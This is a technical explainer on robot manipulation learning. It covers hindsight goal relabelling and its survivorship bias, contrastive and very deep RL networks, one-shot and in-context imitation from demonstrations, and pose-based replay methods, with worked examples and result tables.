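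The best values of k were 4 and 8. With k = 4, four-fifths of the records have a substitute goal, and with k = 8, eight-ninths do. Performance fell for larger values, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to the small share of records that kept their original goals.

They also tried several shaped rewards based on the object's distance from the target, and were surprised that DDPG failed on every task, with or without relabelling. They suggest that these rewards measure something quite different from whether the object ends up near the target. DDPG may also have failed, they say, because a shaped reward penalises moving the box the wrong way, which a clumsy arm does often. Some of the arms learned not to touch the box. They only tried simple formulas, and other groups had trained robots with more elaborate ones, so the result is mainly a warning about how much work shaping takes.

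### Five attempts on the real arm

The experimenters then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical Fetch robot without further training. A separate network estimated the box's position from the robot's head camera. The arm succeeded in two of five trials. The policy had learned from exact positions, so it handled small errors in the estimate poorly. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five trials.

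Five trials are very few, since a policy that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in 20. The set-up was also limited. The experimenters placed a simulated box at the estimated position, ran the policy in the simulator, and had the real arm copy the simulated joint angles at every step. If the real box had slipped, the simulated one would have stayed in the gripper and the arm would have carried on.

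### When success is partly luck

The argument that the goal doesn't affect the physics is valid for a goal chosen before the attempt. Relabelling sets the goal afterwards, when the outcome is known, which causes problems if the outcome depends on chance.

Suppose an arm tosses a mug at a shelf 100 times, and the mug lands on the shelf 10 times and on the floor 90 times. Relabelling gives each toss the goal it reached, so the relabelled data contain 10 tosses for "shelf", all successes, and the 90 failures become successes for "floor".

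The records with original goals only partly offset this. Let k be 4, and suppose the arm was aiming for the shelf in just 10 of the 100 tosses, one of which succeeded. The buffer has those 10 records plus four relabelled copies of each of the 10 tosses that landed on the shelf, for a total of 41 successes and 9 failures. If a mug on the floor earns −1 at every step from then on, its total is −10 with γ = 0.9, so the learned value of a toss is 0.18 × (−10) = −1.8. Carrying the mug to the shelf in four reliable moves is worth −2.71, so the arm will toss the mug, even though the true value of a toss is −9.

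Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias and calculate its size. Leaving out the time remaining and the goal that the policy was pursuing, their result is

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

The left side is how often the next state s′ appears in the relabelled records for goal g. The first term on the right is its true probability. P(g | s′) and P(g | s, a) are the probabilities that relabelling picks g, given the state after the step and given the state and action before it. For the toss, the true probability of the shelf is 0.1, and relabelling picks "shelf" with probability 1 once the mug is there but only 0.1 beforehand, so the left side is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. When each action has only one possible outcome, the ratio of P(g | s′) to P(g | s, a) is 1 and there is no bias.

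The proposed correction trains a network to estimate these two probabilities, which amount to a successor representation of the goals the robot is likely to reach. It then gives less weight to lucky records. But reweighting cannot bring back the failed tosses, since the relabelled data for "shelf" contain none. Schramm and colleagues therefore also replay transitions with goals drawn at random, regardless of what happened. If these make up a share α of the substitute goals, each record gets the weight

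W = P(g | s, a) / ( α · P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · P(g | s′) )

If α = 0.5, the data might contain 100 relabelled successes for "shelf" and 100 tosses assigned the goal "shelf" at random, of which 10 succeeded. Each success has a weight of 0.1 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18 and each failure a weight of 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. The 110 successes then have a total weight of 20 and the 90 failures a total weight of 180, which restores the true success rate of 10%.

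Very uneven weights make learning noisy, so in practice the weights were limited, and a range of roughly 0.77 to 1.3 performed best. For the toss, that range would reduce the apparent success rate only from 55% to 42%, but a single step with a 90% chance of failure is an extreme case.

Their experiments show how badly the bias can distort what a robot learns. In one, the robot had an action that teleported it to a random place and froze it there for the rest of the episode. Ordinary relabelling treats wherever the robot lands as the goal, so every use of this action counts as a perfect success, and the agent trained this way learned to use it every time. In another, a simulated car trained with ordinary relabelling ran a red light, while the one trained with the correction waited. A simulated robot that threw a ball in occasional wind reached 75% success with the correction and 55% without.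 On tasks without randomness, including pushing and sliding with the Fetch arm, the two methods did about equally well.

The evidence from a physical robot is weak. A wheeled robot could take a short route to its goal that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, the corrected method succeeded almost every time. Ordinary relabelling succeeded about half the time, because the robot kept driving into the obstacle. When the experimenters replayed the simulated actions on the real robot, the corrected method scored 6 out of 10 and ordinary relabelling 4 out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

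The correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and its proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption did not hold for the throwing robot, because the wind was fixed at the start of each throw and hidden from the robot. The corrected method still did better on this task, but it underestimated its reward.

An earlier correction, bias-corrected HER, assumes that the next state is independent of the substitute goal. Schramm and colleagues argue that this is wrong, because the goal comes from what happened next. Blier and Ollivier's methods avoid the bias by not relabelling, but their estimates are noisier.

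Survivorship bias is particularly bad for prediction, because someone who reads the action values as forecasts will be too optimistic about the actions most likely to go wrong.

### Choosing better goals

Early in training, an arm mostly reaches places near where it started. If the intended targets are far away, relabelling may make it good at the wrong goals. In *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019) select practice goals from states the arm has already reached, preferring those that are both easy for the current policy and close to the intended targets. They take at most one from each past attempt to keep the goals varied. The arm then pursues these goals in new attempts, so its practice gradually moves towards the real task. They report that this method needs considerably less experience than ordinary relabelling.

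Long tasks make the problem worse. In *Wish You Were Here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots on tasks such as plugging in an audio cable with two arms. They found that goals taken from the robot's own attempts worked poorly, because a robot that has never got near the socket can only practise moving around elsewhere. They instead took goals from a small set of successful demonstrations, which limited practice to states on the way to a solution.

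Relabelling also works with other kinds of task description, including sentences for robots that follow language instructions. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) extends it to agents that are given no task description and must infer their task from experience.

*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more recent method, goal-conditioned hindsight regularization, which tries to learn more from each attempt by adding two terms to the policy's training objective. The first, self-imitation, makes the policy more likely to repeat an action that led to a goal when it is given that goal. For the second, suppose the arm was aiming for the corner of the table and the box passed through three other places. The method runs an older copy of the policy with each of those places as the goal and averages the outputs. It then pulls the policy's behaviour for the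 corner towards this average, on the theory that places along the way may be useful stepping stones.

This theory assumes that all states satisfying a goal have similar prospects of reaching other goals. The sliding task is a counterexample, because a puck passing through a point at speed can go further, while a puck at rest there may be permanently out of the arm's reach. Even so, GCHR outperformed every method it was compared with on all eight simulated tasks, including the sliding task.

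The next table gives success rates in per cent for four of the tasks. GCHR was built on soft actor-critic (SAC), another off-policy method.

| Task | DDPG with relabelling | SAC with relabelling | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch arm, reach a point | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fetch arm, push | 10.2 | 9.4 | 60.5 |
| Fetch arm, pick and place | 15.3 | 10.8 | 35.4 |
| Robot hand, reach a pose | 23.4 | 17.6 | 75.5 |

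These scores look odd next to the 2017 results, where DDPG with relabelling was almost perfect at pushing and pick-and-place. The likely explanation is that Lei and colleagues trained for much less time, with 2,000 steps per epoch compared with at least 40,000 in the 2017 experiments. If so, the table is evidence that GCHR learns faster, but not that it ends up with a more capable arm.

Lei and colleagues also added random noise to the arm's actions in the pushing task. GCHR handled the noise best, while methods that relied entirely on self-imitation were very sensitive to it. Lei and colleagues suggest that those methods implicitly treat outcomes as certain. In the mug toss, for example, an arm that imitates whatever once put the mug on the shelf will also copy its lucky throws.

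### Reaching goals without a reward

Relabelling normally turns a reached goal into a reward and then learns action values from it. Contrastive reinforcement learning skips the reward. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. Training brings the two lists closer together if the goal is a state that the robot reached later in the same attempt, and pushes them apart if the goal comes from a different attempt. The loss for one example is

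loss = −log( exp(−d₁) / ( exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … ) )

where d₁ is the distance to the goal that the robot did reach and the other distances are to goals from other attempts. If d₁ is 1 and two other goals are at a distance of 3, the network gives the right goal a probability of about 79%, for a loss of 0.24. The policy then learns to choose actions whose lists are close to that of the desired goal.

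In principle, this avoids the error with the tossed mug. The toss would be matched with "shelf" 10% of the time and "floor" 90% of the time, so the failures would still count against the toss.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether contrastive learning improves with much deeper networks. Robots trained by reinforcement learning usually have networks of two to five layers, while the largest language models have a hundred or more. The researchers kept training stable with several known techniques, such as shortcuts that let information skip layers. The scores below count the steps, out of 1,000, that a simulated robot spent near its goal.

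| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Training hours, 4 layers | Training hours, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easier pushing | 308 | 762 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Arm, harder pushing | 171 | 410 | 9.7 | 18.5 |
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 | 18.4 | 29.6 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 8.7 | 46.7 |

The fiftyfold improvements on the humanoid tasks are so large partly because the shallow networks hardly worked at all. The gains on the arm tasks, between 2.4 and 5.7 times, are probably a better guide for manipulation. Deep contrastive networks outperformed all the other methods on eight of ten tasks, but SAC with hindsight relabelling gained nothing from more than four layers, so depth helps only with a suitable training method.

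Deeper networks help partly because they explore more and so collect better data. To separate this effect from the ability to learn, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. The robot therefore needs both good data and a network that can learn from it.

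The most relevant result for transfer comes from a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. It trained on goals at most 3 units from the start and was tested on goals up to about 6 units away, on the far side of a wall. A 4-layer network reached only the easiest test goals, while a 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest, apparently because it had learned to combine short trips into a longer one. In a related maze, the 4-layer network's values mostly followed the straight-line distance to the goal, as if there were no wall, while the 64-layer network's values followed the corridor.

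The training runs took between 100 million and 400 million steps. At 20 actions per second, a single real arm would need about two months to complete the shortest. Learning from existing recordings would require less robot time, but the benefit of adding layers mostly disappears. On fixed data, performance fell sharply between 4 and 64 layers in two of three environments and rose slightly in the third.

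### What a goal state leaves open

In the 2017 pushing task, where the goal gave only the box's position, the arm learned a mixture of pushing the box and rolling it over. Both get the box to the target, and the reward doesn't depend on the box's orientation. Rolling is harmless for a plain box but would be a problem for an object that has to stay upright, such as a mug of coffee.

The simulator allowed objects to overlap slightly, and during development the arm learned to press the box into the table so that the contact forces popped it out onto the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues stopped this by adding a penalty for overlap to the reward. Such penalties are compatible with relabelling because they don't depend on the goal, but someone has to notice the behaviour before they can penalise it. Without a penalty, relabelling counts every attempt as a success at reaching some goal, so a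 push that sweeps a glass off the table is still a good example of how to get the box to where it stopped.

An engineer can put more into the goal. Schramm and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must reach a location with zero velocity, and the humanoid BFM-Zero accepts a whole-body pose as a goal. For the mug, the goal could require the mug to be upright and the glass to be still standing in its place. But a goal state describes only how things should end, so it cannot specify how close the mug may pass to the glass on the way.

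Even the goal state can be hard to specify. Davchev and colleagues point out that a plug can be very close to its target position and still not be in the socket. Their system therefore kept a collection of final states from successful insertions, added to it whenever the robot succeeded, and drew the robot's goals from it.

How the robot reaches a goal can also depend on details of training that the person giving the goal never sees. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on open ground, the humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while the one with 16 layers walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, the 64-layer humanoid collapsed trying to get around the wall. With 256 layers, it learned to fold its body forward and propel itself over the top, or to sit on the wall and worm its way across. The instruction was the same every time, and an operator could not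 have predicted from it, or from the 64-layer humanoid's failures, that the next one would go over the wall.

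## Block stacking from one demonstration: networks trained to imitate

A demonstration shows how to reach a goal, while a goal state specifies only the result. A person can give a demonstration without writing a reward formula or choosing features. But the robot can't simply repeat the recorded movements, because the objects may be somewhere else next time. Some systems align the gripper with the object before replaying the recording. Otherwise, the robot has to work out the task from the recording and carry it out from a new starting position.

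Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, trained a network to stack blocks with a simulated Fetch arm after seeing one demonstration. Each task was to arrange two to 10 lettered blocks in towers. In their notation, "ab cd" means block A on top of B and C on top of D. Placing one block on another counts as a stage, so this layout has two stages. The network received the position of every block relative to the gripper, so it did not have to interpret camera images.

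### Training on pairs of demonstrations

A hand-written program supplied 1,000 demonstrations of each of 140 layouts, with the blocks starting in different places. Training then repeats three steps.

1. Pick a layout and two of its demonstrations.
2. Give the network the whole first demonstration and the positions of the blocks at one moment in the second.
3. Adjust the network so that its output is closer to the action the program took at that moment.

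This is behavioural cloning with a demonstration as an extra input. The network needs both the demonstration and the current state to find the right action. Scattered blocks could be the start of any layout, and repeating the movements from the first demonstration would miss the blocks in the second, which start in different places. The network can only reduce its error by extracting the layout from one recording and applying it to the other. The 1,000 demonstrations of a layout give nearly a million ordered pairs to train on.

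After training, the weights stay fixed. A person directs the arm by demonstrating a layout once, even if the arm has never built that layout.

### How the network finds the right block

The network has three modules. The demonstration network turns the recording into a list of numbers for each block at each time step. The context network compares these lists with the current positions of the blocks and produces a short summary, which is the same length for two blocks as for 10. The manipulation network turns this summary into the next movement of the arm. Because the summary is so short, it can hold little more than what matters at that moment, usually the position of the block to pick up or the block to put it on.

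It does this with attention, an operation that gives every block a score and returns an average weighted towards the blocks with high scores:

output = Σ mᵢ · exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the score of block i and mᵢ is the stored information about it, such as its position. Suppose three blocks stand 10, 40 and 70 cm along the table, and the network must output the position of the first. With scores of 6, 0 and 0, the first block gets 99.5% of the weight and the output is 10.2 cm, which is close enough for the gripper to grasp the block. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the output is 19.6 cm, and the gripper would miss. Training therefore favours scores that clearly single out one block.

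The manipulation network receives a position rather than a letter, so it can handle block F the same way as block A. Duan and colleagues checked this with the 24 possible towers of four blocks. Only one was in the training set, but the arm built each tower in 82% to 95% of attempts.

The context network also applies attention to the time steps of the demonstration, which lets it match the current state of the table with the corresponding stage of the recording. In one layout with six stages, the attention concentrated on about six parts of the recording, although nobody had labelled the stages. Duan and colleagues had expected the network to attend to two blocks at once, the one to move and the one to put it on, but it mostly attended to one. This makes sense because the gripper moves toward only one block at a time.

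A demonstration can last for thousands of time steps, so during training the network randomly discards 95% of them. This reduces a recording of 1,000 steps to 50, which saves a lot of time and memory. It also acts as extra training data, because each pass keeps a different 50 steps. But a random selection can miss an important moment, so at test time the experimenters averaged the network's outputs over 10 selections from the same demonstration. On layouts with a single stage, this raised the success rate from 91.9% to 99.1%.

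A simpler experiment suggests that attention helps a network generalize to new demonstrations. A simulated point had to move to the one of 10 landmarks where a demonstration had ended. A recurrent network, which processes the recording step by step, succeeded in 91.9% of trials on demonstrations and starting positions from its training, but only 50.5% on new ones. With attention over the landmarks, it succeeded in 85.9% of trials on new ones.

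### Results on new layouts

The experimenters tested the arm 100 times on each of 43 layouts that were not in the training set. They also trained one version that received only the final state of the demonstration, and another that received "snapshots" (the last frame of every stage). The table gives success rates in per cent on the new layouts.

| Stages | Hand-written program | Full demonstration, DAgger | Full demonstration, cloning | Snapshots | Final state |
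|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| 6 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 35.9 |
| 7 | 46.5 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 29.0 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 20.0 |

The arm did almost as well on new layouts as on training layouts. On six-stage tasks, the version trained with DAgger scored 51.5% on training layouts and 50.6% on new ones. The low scores on long tasks mostly reflect the difficulty of stacking, since the program the network imitated did little better. The differences in the last row are probably noise, because the figures seem to come from 100 trials of a single layout.

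DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner's own attempts, was no better than plain cloning, although it had greatly improved the driving of the kart described earlier. It probably didn't help here because Duan and colleagues added random noise to the program's actions while recording, so the demonstrations already showed how to recover from small errors. In preliminary experiments, they found this noise important for cloning to work well.

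The final state is enough to identify the layout. It worked about as well as the full demonstration for short tasks, but clearly worse for tasks with five or six stages. Duan and colleagues suggest that, without the full demonstration to show the order, the network struggled to decide which block to stack first. They had expected the snapshots to work best, since someone has already picked out the informative frames, and were surprised that the full demonstration did better. They think it did better because randomly discarding time steps gave the network more varied training.

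When the arm attempted layouts with seven stages, 51.5% of its attempts ended in an irrecoverable slip, such as knocking a block off the table, and 8.6% ran out of time. Only 0.8% were classed as ending in the wrong layout, and videos showed that most of these were really slips too. The arm therefore nearly always tried to build what it had been shown, even though it often failed to finish. Wrong layouts were more common when the input was only the final state, reaching 4.3% of attempts at six stages, compared with 0.5% for the full demonstration.

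### Learning from a demonstration by changing the weights

Duan and colleagues' network needed 140,000 demonstrations and exact block positions. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, used far fewer demonstrations and worked from camera images. In their method, the demonstration is not an input to the policy. The robot uses it to change the policy's weights, with a single step of ordinary training:

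θ′ = θ − α ∇L₁(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights before the demonstration and θ′ is the weights after it. L₁ is the squared difference between the network's actions and the demonstrator's, ∇L₁ is the direction of weight change that increases this error fastest, and α is the step size.

One step would normally be far too little to learn a task. The method therefore searches for starting weights from which one step is enough. For each training task, it takes the step on one demonstration, measures the error L₂ on a second demonstration of the same task, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce

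Σ L₂(θ′) = Σ L₂(θ − α ∇L₁(θ))

where the sum runs over the training tasks. Training a system to learn quickly is called meta-learning. A policy with a single weight shows how the step works. Suppose its action is always θ, and the demonstrator moves right, with an action of 1. If θ starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the error is (0 − 1)² = 1, its gradient is −2, and the new weight is 0 − 0.5 × (−2) = 1. A demonstrator who moves left, with an action of −1, would change the same starting weight to −1.

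This update requires the demonstrator's actions, which a video doesn't include. For video-only demonstrations, Finn and colleagues replace L₁ with a learned formula that is applied to the network's internal activity and involves no comparison with a correct action. Training shapes the formula so that a step along its gradient produces a policy that does well on the second demonstration, for which the actions are available.

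In simulation, a robot arm had to push one of two objects to a target after seeing one demonstration with the same object. With objects not seen in training, it succeeded in 85.8% of trials, compared with 78.4% for a recurrent network that received the demonstration as an input. When the demonstration was only a video, the success rates fell to 66.4% for the first method and 34.2% for the recurrent network. Five demonstrations raised the first method's rate from 85.8% to 88.8%.

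The physical test used a PR2 robot, which had to place a held item in one of three containers. It trained on about 1,300 demonstrations with roughly 100 objects. Given one demonstration with unfamiliar objects, it placed the item in the right container in 90% of trials, or 68% if the demonstration was only a video. Those videos came from the robot's own camera, and Finn and colleagues left videos of people to future work. The recurrent network succeeded in 25% of trials, which is no better than choosing a container at random. This comparison is fair for small datasets, but it doesn't show that networks that take a demonstration as input are worse in general, since Duan and colleagues had used about a hundred times as many demonstrations.

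The two approaches also differ in how the robot is reset after a task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning for Robots* that where a system stores information about a task affects how long the information lasts and how to reset it. An engineer can clear the task by removing the demonstration if it is an input, but has to restore the old weights if the demonstration has changed them. Strictly speaking, Finn and colleagues retrain their robot for each task, although the retraining takes one step.

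### What one demonstration leaves open

Duan and colleagues claim in their introduction that demonstrations can "unambiguously communicate essentially any manipulation task". They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they propose using several demonstrations when one doesn't make the objective clear.

Suppose a robot arm is given a recording of a person moving a red mug from the right side of the table to the left shelf. The next day, the table holds a red bowl, a blue mug and a green plate, with the plate where the red mug was. The recording doesn't determine which of them the arm should move, so what it does depends on what the paired demonstrations in its training had in common.

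| Shared by both demonstrations of a training task | Meaning of the new demonstration | Object the arm moves |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | Move red things | Red bowl |
| Kind of object | Move mugs | Blue mug |
| Starting position of the object | Move whatever is in that spot | Green plate |

In one of Finn and colleagues' simulated experiments, the arm had to reach a target of a certain colour. The target's colour was the same in both demonstrations of a task but its position varied, so the network learned to look for the colour. If the researchers had kept the position fixed and varied the colour, the same demonstration would have sent the arm to the same position every time.

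Training sets can also mix these patterns. Suppose 80% of the training tasks were about colour and 20% about the kind of object. The red mug fits both equally well, so the demonstration doesn't change those odds. A network that minimises squared error would do best by averaging. If the red bowl is 10 cm along the table and the blue mug 50 cm, it would aim for 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 cm, where there is nothing to pick up. Many newer systems use diffusion, which starts from random actions and corrects them over several steps. A diffusion policy can commit to one object, but it might move the bowl in four runs and the mug in the fifth. A second demonstration with the red mug would not help, but one with a blue mug would rule out colour.

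The best experimental evidence that training tasks matter comes from Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*. They trained a policy for a two-armed robot on just three ways to fold a sweater. Every attempt began with the sweater lying flat, so the robot could tell which fold to make only from the demonstration. They compared this policy with a similar one that received the name of the fold, and gave each policy 25 attempts per fold.

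| Fold | Correct after a demonstration | Correct after an instruction in words |
|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 19 | 24 |
| Right sleeve | 25 | 25 |
| Bottom up | 15 | 25 |

In six of the failures on the bottom-up fold, the robot folded the right sleeve instead. In the other four, one arm correctly grasped the bottom of the sweater while the other folded the left sleeve. A person would not have found these demonstrations ambiguous. Patel and colleagues suspect that with so few tasks, most of the detail in a recording, such as its length and the exact position of the sweater, is a distraction. An observer also can't spot the error from how the robot moves, because it makes the wrong fold as smoothly as the right one.

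A robot can identify the right object and destination but still use the wrong method. Huang and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts an object in the right place but doesn't grip it by the handle as required. Duan and colleagues scored only the final layout, so their tests would have counted this as a success.

### In-context imitation since 2024

Researchers now usually call this approach in-context imitation, after language models that learn a task from examples in their input. Newer systems keep their weights fixed, as Duan and colleagues' network did, but they use cameras and handle a much wider range of tasks.

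Collecting demonstrations of so many tasks takes a lot of work. *Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024) avoids most of this work by generating movements that have no purpose. A program puts random objects in a simulated scene, picks random points on or near them, and moves a virtual gripper from point to point, sometimes with an object attached. It then moves the objects and repeats the sequence relative to their new positions. The network receives some of these recordings and has to predict the movements in another. The movements don't have to be physically possible, because the network is learning how to follow a demonstration, and the real demonstration will later show what works.

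After training on about 700,000 such recordings, the network was given two demonstrations of each of 24 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar, and succeeded in 71% of trials. Vosylius and Johns then trained it further on 12 of these tasks, with 20 demonstrations of each, which raised its success rate on the other 12 to 82%. The three methods they compared it with scored between 31% and 43%. After some extra training on five other tasks, it averaged 89% success over 16 everyday tasks on a physical Sawyer arm, with 10 trials of each.

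In their experiments, using more than two demonstrations made almost no difference if the test used the same objects as the demonstrations. If the test object had a new shape, the success rate over four tasks rose from 40% with one demonstration to 90% with four, each using a different object. For unplugging a charger, successes rose from zero to seven out of 10. Varied examples presumably help the network work out which parts of the object matter.

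Instant Policy resolves some of the ambiguity in advance, because it receives only the shapes of objects that another program has picked out of the camera image. It gets no colour information, so a demonstration with a red mug cannot lead it to select objects by colour. It also has no way of avoiding collisions, so it could hit a glass next to the mug.

To find out what kind of training data works best, Patel and colleagues trained a policy on up to 2,000 computer-generated drawings, then tested how well it copied new drawings by people after one demonstration of each. For a fixed total number of demonstrations, using more drawings worked better than using more demonstrations of each drawing. Performance on new drawings kept improving up to about 1,000 training drawings. In a simpler set of simulated manipulation tasks, a few hundred training tasks were enough for the policy to benefit from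 demonstrations. Judging by these results, Duan and colleagues' 1,000 demonstrations of each of 140 layouts were probably a poor use of data.

The policy's error on new drawings was 80.7% lower than that of a policy that saw only the finished picture. It achieved this by following the recording closely, with its attention moving along the demonstration as it drew. When the experimenters erased part of the drawing, its attention jumped back to the matching moment and continued from there. Removing the recorded actions from the demonstration made the policy less accurate, since copying a drawing depends on the movements themselves. Duan and colleagues' network had never used recorded actions for stacking, which requires only the order of the blocks.

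Other work has extended the approach to finer manipulation. *ContextFlow* (2026) reports that, on configurations not seen in training, its results on a physical two-armed robot match those of large models fine-tuned for each task. *ICLR* (2026), short for in-context imitation learning with visual reasoning, adds reasoning traces to the demonstration and finds that they help on unseen tasks. One of its experiments used only seven simulated tasks for training and three for testing.

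Two companies published results from much larger models in August 2026. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on 10 short tasks, such as opening a zip, after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The company did not train the model on pairs of demonstrations, and says the ability emerged from training on a large amount of physical activity. Ten steps of further training on about 50 demonstrations per task raised the average to 83%. This further training resembles Finn and colleagues' method, except that Generalist AI did not choose the starting weights to make quick learning possible.

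Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a model trained much like Duan and colleagues' network, but on up to 100,000 hours of data and with demonstrations that may come from a different scene or body. On unseen tasks lasting up to 10 minutes, it completed 66% of steps after watching one video, while a version instructed in words completed 9%. With only 1,000 hours of data and on familiar tasks, the version instructed in words did better, at 53% to 43%, which fits the sweater experiment.

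These are the companies' own figures. The 66% is a success rate per step, and people stepped in after failures so that the experimenters could score every step. If the steps were independent, a robot with this rate would finish a 10-step task without help less than 2% of the time. The model often retries after a mistake, so its actual chance of finishing may be higher. Skild AI also found that its success rate fell significantly when objects were placed so that the robot had to use the opposite arm from the one in the demonstration.

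Both models sometimes depart from what they were shown. In one of Skild AI's examples, the demonstrator waters a plant with a watering can, but the robot has only a cup of water and uses that. In another, the demonstrator drops an egg too early and makes a mess, but the robot does the same step carefully. Agents in other experiments, by contrast, have kept following a demonstrator who led them wrong. Both of Skild AI's demonstrators probably wanted the robot to depart from what they did, but operators don't always want this. Generalist AI reports that models fine-tuned only to put one block in one bowl sometimes sort blocks by colour or category as well. An operator who wanted the other blocks left alone could not have predicted this from the demonstrations.

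## Replaying one demonstration after aligning the robot with the object

A robot that only replays a recorded motion will not take on extra tasks, such as sorting blocks that nobody mentioned, but simple replay works only if the object is exactly where it was during the demonstration. Edward Johns's group at Imperial College London has developed a form of one-shot imitation that corrects for changes in the object's position. The robot estimates how the object has moved since the demonstration, moves its gripper to the matching place, and replays the demonstrator's motion from there.

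The method divides a task into two phases. In the alignment phase, the gripper can take any route to the right starting place, just as a plug can approach a socket along many paths. In the interaction phase, when the plug goes in, the exact motion matters. The robot uses geometry to align the gripper, then replays the recorded motion. It still uses neural networks to find the object in the camera image and estimate how the object has moved, but these are trained on other objects before the task is demonstrated.

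### Moving the motion with the object

A pose is a position together with an orientation. Vitiello, Dreczkowski and Johns (2023), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning: A Pose Estimation Perspective*, derive the gripper's new pose in one line:

G′ = M′ M⁻¹ G

Here M is the mug's pose during the demonstration, M′ is its pose now, and G is the gripper's pose at some moment in the demonstration. M⁻¹G is the gripper's pose relative to the mug, so M′M⁻¹G places the gripper in the same pose relative to the mug in its new position. The robot has no 3D model of the mug, so it estimates only M′M⁻¹, which describes how the mug has moved, by comparing a colour and depth image from before the demonstration with a new one.

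In a two-dimensional example, each position on the table is a pair of distances in centimetres, the first to the right and the second away from the robot. Between the demonstration and the new scene, someone moves the mug and turns it 90° anticlockwise.

| | Demonstration | New scene |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the mug | (40, 20) | (60, 30) |
| Handle points | right | away from the robot |
| Gripper starts at | (50, 20) | (60, 40) |
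| Gripper points | left | towards the robot |
| Gripper after moving 5 cm forward | (45, 20) | (60, 35) |

In the demonstration, the gripper starts 10 cm to the right of the mug's centre, an offset of (10, 0). The turn changes this offset to (0, 10), so the gripper now starts at (60, 30) + (0, 10) = (60, 40). The robot then replays the recorded motion, moving the gripper 5 cm forward, closing the fingers and lifting. "Forward" is relative to the gripper, so the gripper now moves towards the robot and still reaches the handle.

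In practice, the robot uses the formula only for the first pose and then repeats the recorded velocities. Vitiello and colleagues found that following a fully transformed path made the arm jerky.

### How an error in the pose reaches the gripper

The replay does not correct errors in the object's estimated position. If the estimate puts the mug 1 cm too far to the right, the gripper starts 1 cm too far to the right and stays offset by that amount.

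An error in the estimated rotation turns the gripper by the same angle and can also shift the gripper. The robot estimates the mug's movement in the camera's coordinates, so an error in rotation alone swings the gripper around the camera. If the camera is 80 cm away, an error of 2° can shift the gripper by up to 80 × sin 2° ≈ 2.8 cm.

To find out how much error a task can tolerate, Vitiello and colleagues replayed demonstrations of ten everyday tasks about 1,500 times, with the gripper starting at various distances from the correct place. With the camera 80 cm away, a pose error of about 2 cm or 2° would reduce the average success rate to about 50%.

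By that standard, none of the eight pose estimators they tested looked good enough. The one that did best on the real robot had average errors of 9.8 cm and 9.4° in simulation, yet it succeeded in 78% of 100 real trials with the object turned by up to 45°. They attribute this to errors in position and rotation often partly cancelling out. This estimator predicts the rotation and then lines up the centres of the two views of the object, so a rotation error swings the gripper around the mug rather than around the distant camera. At 10 cm from the mug's centre, an error of 2° shifts the gripper by only 0.35 cm. A few very large errors probably also raised the averages, since the standard deviations were about 15 cm and 15°.

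Success varied a lot between tasks. The robot grasped a mug by its handle in all ten trials but inserted a plug in only two. It also did worse the further the object was from its place in the demonstration, because the camera then saw it from a different angle. Vitiello and colleagues therefore recommend giving demonstrations in the middle of the workspace.

### Correcting the alignment on the way

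An earlier system from the same group, described in *Demonstrate Once, Imitate Immediately (DOME)* (Valassakis, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2022), aligns the arm using repeated estimates from a wrist camera instead of a single estimate. The demonstrator first moves the gripper to a suitable starting pose near the object, where the camera takes a picture. Later, one network finds the object in the live image, and another compares it with the stored picture and outputs the differences in position, size and rotation. The arm moves to reduce these differences, and the process repeats until the two images match. The robot then replays the demonstration.

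Because the robot compares the live image with the stored one repeatedly, errors in the live image tend to average out. A mistake in outlining the object in the stored image is more harmful because it affects every comparison.

The researchers tested DOME on seven tasks, including hammering a plastic nail and scooping up a small bag. Each task had 30 trials, half of them with other objects on the table. Success rates ranged from 93% to 100% without the other objects and from 87% to 100% with them. A behavioural cloning policy trained on one demonstration failed every time, unsurprisingly, since the demonstration covered only one path to one position. Johns's 2021 method, which DOME builds on, succeeded in about 75% of trials without other objects, but it needed roughly an hour of extra data collection and training per task.

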